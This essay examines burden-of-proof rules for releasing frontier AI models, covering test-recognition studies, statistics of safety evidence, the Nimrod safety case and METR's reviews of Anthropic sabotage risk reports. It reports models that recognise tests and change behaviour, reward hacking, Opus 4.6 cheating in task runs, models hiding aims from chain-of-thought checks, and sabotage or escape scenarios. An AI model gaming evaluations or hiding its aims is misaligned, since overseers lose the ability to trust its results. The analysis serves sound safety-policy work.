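Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed this suspicion. But the effect was not systematic. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, guessed that it was expected to pour a liquid for the test, and poured it.

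*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy developed at OpenAI. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Because the conversations were real, the new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in ordinary use. The researchers' forecasts of how often it would misbehave after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate.

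The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a way of earning reward in training without doing the task as intended. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An outside judge who knew about this error might want to multiply a developer's forecast by 20 before comparing it with the limit. If the developer had to show safety before release, this would make its case harder to prove. The same uncertainty would help the developer if critics instead had to prove that the rate was too high, because they would find that harder to do.

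The method also works better for common misbehaviour than for catastrophes. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 3 in every 100,000 cases, and they still recommend traditional stress tests for rare dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise notes in its change log that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

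Evaluators are sometimes too uncertain to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. A missing assessment is not evidence of danger, so it would not stop a release under a rule that allows release unless a model is shown to be dangerous. If the developer had to show safety first, it would need to find other evidence or wait.

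### One hundred models

Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe. Tests correctly classify half of each group and are inconclusive for the rest. The outside body then knows that 45 models are safe and 5 are dangerous, but it cannot tell which of the other 50 are dangerous.

Suppose a reviewer assesses 100 AI models, 90 safe and 10 dangerous, and can identify only half of each group. If developers may release any model not shown to be dangerous, the reviewer blocks 5 dangerous models, and developers release the other 5 along with all 90 safe ones. If developers must first show that a model is safe, the reviewer allows only the 45 models it knows to be safe, so developers release no dangerous models but hold back 45 safe ones.

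The gap between the rules consists entirely of the open cases, and it closes as tests improve:

| Share of models that tests settle | Released under release-unless-shown-dangerous | Released under show-safe-first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 safe, 10 dangerous | None |
| Half | 90 safe, 5 dangerous | 45 safe |
| 90% | 90 safe, 1 dangerous | 81 safe |
| All | 90 safe | 90 safe |

In this example, the reversal holds back nine safe models for every dangerous one it stops. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. This seems likely if "dangerous" means that the model could help someone kill thousands of people, but it probably isn't true if it means that the model sometimes gives bad tax advice. The ratio depends on how common dangerous models are. If one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the reversal would hold back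 999 safe models for each dangerous one.

Less is lost if the safe models are only delayed. A developer can run more tests or add safeguards and apply again, and some of the 45 would then pass. But until then, people can't use those models, which could have helped in medicine or in finding security flaws.

When developers cannot rule out a danger, they also have options between releasing a model and blocking it, such as adding safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) documents this practice at OpenAI and Anthropic.

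The example favours the show-safe-first rule by assuming that tests never clear a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose instead that tests correctly identify five of the ten dangerous models, wrongly clear two and are inconclusive for the other three. Developers would still release five dangerous models under the release-unless-shown-dangerous rule, but under the show-safe-first rule they would now release two instead of none. Reversing the burden helps when the judge knows that the evidence is inconclusive, but not when a dangerous model recognises and passes every test, leaving the judge confident that it is safe.

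### What a developer gains by testing

So far the amount of testing has been fixed, but developers choose how much to do, and the rule affects that choice. Suppose they cut back until tests establish whether a model is safe or dangerous for only 10 of the 100 models. Under the release-unless-shown-dangerous rule, releases rise from 95 to 99, because tests now expose one dangerous model instead of five. Under the show-safe-first rule, releases fall from 45 to 9.

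If developers instead improve their tests until the results are conclusive for 90% of the models, releases fall from 95 to 91 under a rule that allows release unless a model is shown to be dangerous, and rise from 45 to 81 under a rule that requires a model to be shown safe first.

When a developer is already allowed to release its model, passing a safety test gives it no new permission, but failing one could take that permission away. A developer that tests less keeps its permission. When a developer must first show that its model is safe, it can't release without testing, because it would have no evidence to show.

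This argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. Developers already do a great deal of testing without a rule that they must show safety first, because customers ask for it, they fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and many of their employees worry about the risks. The incentive to avoid tests is probably strongest for expensive searches for rare dangers, since customers are unlikely to notice if a developer skips those searches.

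If developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it, better testing methods also become valuable to them, because a better test can settle an undecided case and allow the release. Buhl and colleagues make the related, more general point that developers have little reason to invent better tests when a regulator prescribes particular ones, whereas a safety case lets them use whatever method best supports the argument.

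However, developers can pursue the reward for passing tests in bad ways, such as repeating the tests until a batch has no failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, a batch of 300 tests has about a 5% chance of being perfect, so a developer that runs 14 batches has a better-than-even chance of getting a perfect one to show. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore require testers to set the number of tests and the rule for passing before they see any results. An outside judge could insist on this and on seeing every batch, because a judge who saw only the perfect batch would reward the developer without learning how safe the model is.

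### How convincing the argument must be

The comparison of bounds assumed a standard of proof, because bounds have a confidence level. Suppose an outside judge estimates, from all the evidence, the probability that the model's risk is above the limit. With a 95% standard, critics who bear the burden of proof can stop a release only if that probability is above 95%, and a developer who bears it can win approval only if the probability is below 5%. Between 5% and 95%, the model is released if critics bear the burden and held back if the developer does.

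As the standard falls, that middle range shrinks:

| Confidence that the rule demands | Probability of excessive risk at which the two rules disagree | Clean tests needed to show a failure rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% to 99% | About 460 |
| 95% | 5% to 95% | About 300 |
| 75% | 25% to 75% | About 140 |
| 50% | Only an exact tie | About 70 |

When the standard of proof is 50%, as in most civil cases, shifting the burden to the developer makes little difference to the result once the developer has presented some evidence. The judge decides whether the risk is more likely than not to be above the limit, and the burden settles the case only if the chances are exactly even, in which case the side that carries it loses. Requiring the developer to present evidence still has some value.

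Shifting the burden of proof to the developer can also make release easier, if the standard of proof is weak enough. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a model's risk is too high. If critics had to show that the risk is more likely than not too high, they would stop the release. If the developer only had to offer a reasonable argument for safety, it might get approval, because an argument with a 40% chance of being right can be reasonable.

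A strict standard is hard to meet when an argument has many parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The fragment has seven parts, all of which must hold. A judge who was 95% confident in each part would be only about 70% confident in the conclusion. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the judge would need 99.3% confidence in each part.

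The calculation treats the seven parts as independent. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer might do better by supporting one claim with several different arguments, so that the claim is still supported if one fails. But they expect a complete safety case to be harder to support than a fragment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* similarly finds that moving from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

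A full standard therefore has two numbers, the limit on risk and the confidence that the risk is below it. Barrett and colleagues compare them to a weather forecast and its reliability. A forecaster may predict sun for tomorrow, and past results may show that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. If a rule sets only the limit, a developer can meet it by claiming that the risk is below the limit, even with little reason to believe so.

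Suppose a policy asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is "very low" but sets no confidence level or failure rate. Its wording would allow one judge to require 75% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100 attempts, and another to require 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million. The first standard would take about 140 tests without a failure, and the second about 4.6 million.

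Vague wording also lets a judge set the limit after seeing the evidence. The risk of model C could be as high as 1 in 50. If the judge can take "very low" to mean 1 in 40, the developer has shown that the model is safe enough. A judge who can always place the limit just above the upper bound will release the same models under either rule.

Developers may still have reason to state confidence in words rather than numbers. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence, and a made-up figure can look more scientific than an honest description. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some engineers they respect refuse to assign probabilities to design faults because they think doing so wastes resources and invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two sides disagree about which practices make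 accidents rarer, and that probabilities are the natural way to argue about that.

A strict numerical safety requirement offers no protection if whoever judges the system accepts weak evidence that it has been met. Littlewood and Strigini's summary of aircraft software certification around 1990 was that the rules demanded a very low probability of failure, nobody could prove it in practice, and certifiers therefore accepted some other, insufficient method. Some people called this summary a caricature. Others accepted the same facts but defended the practice, arguing that certifiers could not reasonably demand an impossible proof.

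In other industries, technical standards help settle how much safety work is enough. Barrett and colleagues cite ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, and note that frontier AI had no equivalent, so developers decided for themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) still listed the question of how to make developers' criteria for accepting risk consistent enough for outsiders to compare.

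### Is the duty a ban?

One of Akash's readers objected that a duty to prove safety would be a ban if officials enforced it literally. If they enforced it loosely, developers might satisfy it without doing much for safety, either by producing thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies could afford or by proving something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur.

The objection is correct if developers must show zero risk, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests, about 3/n, never reaches zero. But supporters of safety cases do not ask for zero risk. Buhl and colleagues take "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, and they acknowledge that developers can rarely prove the claims in a safety case with certainty. With a risk limit of 1% and a 95% confidence standard, a developer would need about 300 clean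 tests, which does not amount to a ban.

The limit can also be comparative. Developers of self-driving cars commonly argue that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, and Buhl and colleagues mention this as a possible model. They also describe a system, common in other industries, that divides risk into three zones. Risk in the top zone is not allowed. In the middle zone, the company must take every reasonable measure to reduce the risk further, and in the bottom zone it doesn't have to do anything more.

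This reply works less well for the gravest risks. A limit of one in ten million per year is not zero, but a developer relying only on tests could never show that it had met that limit. This may not matter for a weak model, whose developer can use an inability argument. For a more capable model, the developer needs a convincing argument about the model's safeguards or aims, and if nobody can yet make one, the duty to show safety is in effect a ban.

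In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini set out the choices that remain when nobody can show that a system meets a strict requirement. Society can use the system with limited confidence in its safety, decline to use it, or set a less strict requirement, at least for the system's early life. They preferred deciding openly what risk is acceptable to stretching a technical argument beyond what the evidence could prove.

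A less strict requirement is easier to accept when few people use the system. If a model's yearly risk grows in proportion to the number of conversations, a release to 1% of the expected users can have a failure rate 100 times as high and stay within the same yearly risk limit. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases may have to cover specific applications instead of general release. The developer could start with a small group of vetted users, collect evidence from real use, and then present a stronger case for a wider release.

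A narrower release works best for harms that grow with use and that people can notice and correct. It helps less when a single failure could be catastrophic, such as the theft of the model's weights or a model escaping its developer's control, because a small release may carry much of the same risk as a large one. If neither a narrower release nor better evidence can bring the upper bound on risk below the limit, the developer has to withhold the model until someone finds a better argument or the authority decides to accept more risk.

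## When the developer writes the argument

A judge with no stake in a release still has to work with the evidence the developer provides. A developer that writes its own safety case decides which hazards to discuss, which tests to report and what to compare the results with. Those choices can make a model look safer than it is, even if every statement in the document is true.

### Choosing the evidence

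A safety case might show convincingly that a model poses little risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but never mention election interference, which the model could be very good at. In its first risk report, Anthropic argued over 104 pages how much risk its models pose overall. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the report, found some risks "conspicuously missing". It proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which Anthropic would explain why it left out any risk that another major lab covers. For some risks, a sentence or two would be enough.

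The choice of comparison also matters. Suppose 4% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task with a search engine, 11% with a rival's model that is already on the market, and 12% with the new model. The developer can truthfully write that its model triples the success rate compared with a search engine, or that it adds one percentage point compared with the rival's model. The second figure reflects marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available models. If ten successive models each add one point, the success rate rises by ten points, even though each developer truthfully reported a small increase.

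Developers also choose between test set-ups, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring that surround a model in a test. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of ten independent set-ups has a 20% chance of missing it. A developer that picks one set-up in advance and reports the result will wrongly report a clean result 20% of the time. If it runs all ten and may report whichever it likes, it can report a clean result whenever at least one set-up misses the danger. The chance of that is

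1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

A developer's evidence can end up skewed toward reassuring results without anyone cheating. An engineer who gets an alarming result will naturally check the set-up for bugs. Complicated set-ups usually have some, so the engineer finds one and drops the test. If nobody checks the set-ups behind reassuring results as carefully, those results stay in the argument even when their set-ups have bugs too.

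If the developer tries many test set-ups and reports only a clean result, that result gives the judge almost no evidence that the model is safe. Suppose the judge starts with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and a safe model always passes. A clean result from a set-up chosen in advance lowers that chance to about 2%. A clean result picked from ten set-ups lowers it only to about 9%, because a dangerous model is nearly as likely as a safe one to pass at least one of the ten. A judge who doesn't know about the other nine set-ups will wrongly put the chance at about 2%.

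If the developer instead fixes all ten set-ups in advance and reports every result, a dangerous model will on average set off eight alarms. The chance that all ten set-ups miss the danger is 0.2^10, about one in ten million. Other rules give results in between:

| What the developer must show | Chance that a dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| One clean set-up, chosen in advance | 20% |
| One clean set-up, picked afterwards from ten | 89% |
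| Three clean set-ups, picked afterwards from ten | 32% |
| Five clean set-ups, picked afterwards from ten | 3% |
| Five clean set-ups, picked afterwards from 50 | 98% |
| Ten clean set-ups, all chosen in advance | 1 in 10 million |

Asking for more clean results therefore helps only if the judge knows how many set-ups the developer tried.

The one-in-ten-million figure is too low, because real set-ups share blind spots. A model that recognises one set-up as a test may recognise all ten. If there is a 5% chance of a blind spot that hides the danger from all ten, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. The judge's 10% would then fall to about 0.6%, still well below 9%.

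A fixed plan can be awkward because test set-ups break and testers think of better ones. The developer could still change the plan, as long as it reported each change and the reason. Unplanned tests are also still useful for finding danger. Selection exaggerates reassuring results, so an alarming result from outside the plan still deserves attention.

Full reporting also lets outsiders check whether the results support the developer's conclusion. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues could reanalyse the published Gemini tests because they knew how many times each model had failed at each step. They could not have done so from a summary stating only that the models had failed the task.

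### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed into a bay that contained a very hot pipe and no fire suppression system. Engineers had introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and the aircraft's safety case should have caught them.

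*The Nimrod Review* (2009), published by the UK government, is the report of an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. According to its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third and signed off BAE's work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

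BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

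BAE's conduct at the handover went well beyond a biased choice of evidence. But Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread belief among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to worry about an open hazard, and writing the safety case became paperwork. The aircraft's record was also worse than they assumed. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct of the same kind had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

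Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Investigators did not have most of the wreckage. But the safety case would have been bad even if the fire had started some other way, because the people who wrote it had not properly assessed an obvious hazard.

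Many military safety cases had similar faults. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained that their writers argued that equipment was safe instead of examining why it might not be. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would stop assuming safety. He wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly.

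### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached and to overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made it central to her criticism of safety cases, which she set out in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised in a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014).

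Leveson argues that this bias leads people to write incorrect safety cases, and that most of the published ones she has seen are incorrect. Reviewers have the same bias, so adding a reviewer doesn't solve the problem. She expects detailed rules based on past accidents to work better than letting each company make its own argument. She points out that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on such rules. She also notes that few objective studies have compared the two approaches.

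Leveson's objection also applies to the evidence in a safety case. In a 2020 talk, described in *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she said that hazard analysis can find problems but cannot prove there are none. Supporters of safety cases ask only for proof of low risk, but a team that does hazard analysis to complete a safety argument has a reason to stop looking early.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's safety-case rules for offshore oil and gas, answers Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says this is why British and Australian regulators put so much emphasis on challenging what companies write. He considers Nimrod a seriously flawed example that is weak evidence about well-run systems. He adds that detailed rules have a similar weakness, because it is hard to prove that anyone who follows them will be safe.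 Tracy White, replying to Leveson on the mailing list, writes that people used to detailed rules tend to argue that a system is safe because they completed the required tasks, without explaining why those tasks were enough.

Another engineer, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and sees no systematic bias. This suggests that safety cases may be no worse than the alternative, but both could still be biased. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some criticisms, which they say rest on false premises, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible.

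Leveson's preferred alternative, detailed rules written by regulators, is harder to apply to frontier AI than to aircraft. Regulators can write such rules for aircraft because they have decades of accidents to learn from. They have no comparable record for models that could help someone make a weapon, and creating one would require the kind of harm the rules are meant to prevent.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, tries to reduce the bias while the author is still writing the safety case. His example is an insulin pump. The author begins with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, but treats it as an open question and divides it into claims about three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Before dividing these claims further, the author looks for reasons the argument so far might be wrong, and repeats this at every level. Independent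 reviewers examine the result.

Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the claim is true. If a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, a conversation in which the model gave such help would be a rebuttal. A sign that the model had recognised that it was being tested would be an undercutting challenge. An author who looks only for rebuttals could miss the second problem.

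This should catch honest oversights, but it protects less against an author under pressure to release, who can answer weak objections well and leave out the strong ones.

### Arguing for a finished model

Pressure on the author is greatest when the product already exists. Hawkins warns that a safety case written at the end of development comes too late to influence the design and adds to the pressure to show that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave also describes in his speech what the safety researcher Tim Kelly called an "apologetic" safety case. Nobody wants to pay for a redesign, so its authors admit that something doesn't quite work as intended and explain why this is acceptable.

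Feakins and colleagues see the same problem in frontier AI, where safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model. Safety engineers, by contrast, start a safety case early in development and update it until the system is retired. The researchers call a safety case that only confirms a decision "paper safety".

Starting a safety case early could give a developer more ways to address the risk of biological and chemical weapons, which concerns Feakins and colleagues. Models learn about these subjects from their training data, so a developer that identifies the hazard before training can change the data or the training method. After training, it can still add safeguards, but removing the knowledge may require expensive retraining, and customers may already be waiting. Feakins and colleagues also want managers to consider the dangers of a new kind of model before building it, for instance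 one that performs better but whose reasoning is harder for people to read.

In their own sketch, they consider two hazards (help with such weapons and a model that deceives its developer) and base the safety argument for each on controls during development, at release and afterwards. They don't accuse AI researchers of wanting empty paperwork, and they praise the rigour of the testing. Some of the work they criticise mentions development, though in little detail.

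The criticism matters for a rule that developers must show safety before release. If the developer only has to submit a safety case at release, it can put off writing it until the model is finished. A regulator could instead require the developer to open a hazard log, a running record of known hazards and what the company is doing about them, before training begins. If the entries were reliably dated, a judge could also see which tests the developer had planned and which it later dropped.

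### Safety cases or risk reports

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that instead of safety cases, companies should publish reports that collect the evidence on catastrophic risk and discuss the biggest problems with their own precautions. He worries that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, making their judgement worse, because their task would be to argue that the model is safe.

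Greenblatt expects developers who concentrate on safety cases to write bad ones, and their employees to become less likely to look for evidence of risk. He concedes that companies might suppress such evidence under either approach. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* also quotes his concern about tests that would go into a safety case if they indicated safety but would change nobody's actions if they indicated danger. This is the ten-set-up problem again, except that the developer can carry on without hiding the alarming result.

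Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is criticising badly done safety cases, since a proper one collects evidence about risk throughout development. That answers only part of his objection, because a team could collect evidence from the first day and still be aiming to show that the model is safe.

A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog doubted that the name would make much difference, because a company unwilling to discuss extreme dangers in a safety case would probably not discuss them in a risk report either. The commentary on Anthropic's first risk report gives this some support, since it found important risks missing from a document of the kind Greenblatt prefers. In Britain, Haddon-Cave recommended "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it.

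Greenblatt suggests that a developer could include a safety case in its risk report and criticise it there. He also wants developers to say when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are very safe. Such a statement would block a release if developers had to show safety first, but under today's practice it would mostly inform the public. He doubts that failing to demonstrate safety would be enough to trigger strong action.

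### Why the developer should still write it

An outsider could write the safety case to avoid the developer's bias, but would know much less about the model. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that British regulators set safety goals and leave companies to work out how to meet them, on the theory that developers and operators are best placed to do so. This is especially true in industries that change faster than regulators can update detailed rules. An AI developer knows what went into the training data, which tests failed for technical reasons, and which odd behaviour its staff noticed and never explained.

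Other industries have tried hiring outsiders to write safety cases. Haddon-Cave quotes a railway inspector who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London that using consultants for this was "completely ineffective". Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be "home-grown", by which he meant that the armed services and their regulator should take over the job from industry, including the manufacturer. He wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to have a major role. None of those people had helped to write the Nimrod safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

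A company that runs a model on its own servers is both the model's manufacturer and its operator. By Haddon-Cave's advice, the employees who monitor misuse and handle incidents should help those who trained the model write the safety case. A company that lets customers download its model knows less about how people use it, so its claim to be the best author is weaker.

Writing a safety case can also teach its author something. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review of Britain's safety-case rules by the consultancy Vectra, which found that some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way until they wrote one. Joshua Clymer says in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* that most of the value of AI safety cases will probably come from clearer thinking among researchers, which is almost the opposite of Greenblatt's prediction.

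Clymer gives an example from his own work. A model might turn against people too rarely for any test to catch, but often enough for it to happen in at least one of the copies in use. That copy could then pass on the reasoning that had persuaded it, and soon every copy would be hostile. He says he is considering this problem only because he tried to work out a complete safety case. His tentative solution is to use a variety of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

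The evidence for these benefits is thin. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, although no one has conclusively shown that they work. Clymer and Greenblatt are giving their impressions, and both may be right about different people. Researchers may learn a lot from writing a safety case if they are free to pursue their worries, but those with a release date next week may instead learn how to defend the model.

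Requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it worsens this conflict. Writing the argument helps most when the author finds a gap and records it, but under this rule a recorded gap may prevent the release. The company could keep a candid document for its engineers and send the judge a more flattering one. To discourage this, the judge could ask for the working records, including the hazard log and every planned test, and treat a known hazard that the developer left out as a stronger reason to refuse release than one it disclosed.

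## When the developer chooses who checks the argument

A judge can demand a developer's hazard log and its full list of planned tests, but somebody then has to read them and work out whether the argument holds. For frontier models, an outside organisation often does this at the developer's invitation. The developer decides what the reviewer may see and when the review starts, and has often kept the right to stop the reviewer from publishing.

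### What a reviewer can find

Some faults are visible in the argument itself. In 2025 Anthropic pointed out that people could easily trick Claude Opus 4 with hidden instructions, and took this as one sign that the model was too unreliable for complex sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, replied that how easily a model is tricked is barely any evidence of how well it handles complex tasks. Any careful reader could have noticed that Anthropic's fact, though true, didn't support its claim.

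Checking the evidence takes more access. The reviewer may need the raw results, the wording of a survey, or a conversation with the engineer who ran a test. Even with that access, a reviewer takes some facts on trust. METR asked how much more computing power had gone into training one Anthropic model than another, and received estimates it could not directly verify.

Hazards that the developer never considered are hard to spot because they aren't in the safety case. Reviewers can write their own list of hazards before reading the developer's, so that the developer's list doesn't influence theirs. This takes time, and reviewers need to know how the company will use the model.

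### Anthropic's pilot report

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two models it had already released, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little sabotage risk. This is the risk that a model with the wrong aims, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Its case rested largely on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

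According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's aims, and answers to follow-up questions. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests during training. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, and METR managed to interview one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

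The follow-up questions uncovered a mistake. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before answering, and people can read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The error was unintentional, but it might well have survived if METR had accepted the first answer.

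METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but three significant issues remained:

- A model might learn to pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning about them.
- It might recognise tests in the same way, so Anthropic had overstated how far it could trust its tests of the model's aims.
- For some kinds of sabotage, Anthropic had not explained how it decided that they were too complex for the model.

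METR still considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely, because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of the objections. Those changes improved the report, but readers of the published review could not see most of the problems METR had originally found.

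METR's review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4. Anthropic launched the model in May 2025, METR officially began work on August 20, and the review is dated October 28.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026. METR returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, and METR finished its updated review the next day. This time METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed.

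METR again saw a draft of the internal review and the unredacted report, including five passages that Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, METR's verdict was "Uncertain" on one of the four claims supporting this conclusion, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests.

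METR had two main objections. It expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests of the model's aims had not caught, so those tests could have missed something worse. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it warned that it had not checked the two models in the same way.

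METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if given better tools. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. METR worried that the contact had put pressure on them.

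METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones in response to Anthropic's revisions. One significant issue was that Anthropic had based a central argument on a single stage of training, although bad aims could also arise in other stages. The other was that it had not clearly described which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Anthropic could address such objections in a few days by rewriting the argument. Most of the remaining objections called for new experiments, such as measuring how often the model recognised that it was being tested. METR was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad aims.

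Private answers settled some other points. METR had worried that some training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic explained that it had scanned the tasks for this. The scan had failed on 4% of them, but people had done a basic check of those, and they seemed no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed problems with a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on the test than reported, which was reassuring about the model, but the disclosure also made METR slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

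Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review but didn't use it. METR reworded only one minor issue, to protect confidential information. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

### The section on automated research

METR's next review, published in May 2026, covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That section was about the danger that a model might automate research and development, which could make AI or weapons advance faster than people can manage. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of such a catastrophe because the model couldn't yet do the work of the company's own researchers. Its main evidence was the same 16-person survey.

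For this review, Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with employees, an internal review, and some of its data on whether AI was speeding up its research. METR had written in March that all five employees changed their answers to negative ones, but it learned from this material that one of them had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

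METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies a larger problem with the survey. The most reassuring answer an employee could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was one in a million would have ticked the same box. Even if all 16 employees had ticked it and judged perfectly, the survey could not have shown that the chance was small.

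METR also doubted that employees could judge this accurately, because its earlier trials had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work. The survey's wording may also have influenced their answers, since it referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". And a model could make AI progress dangerously fast without fully replacing anyone, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

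METR judged the conclusion right but the evidence for it inadequate. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original risk report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research.

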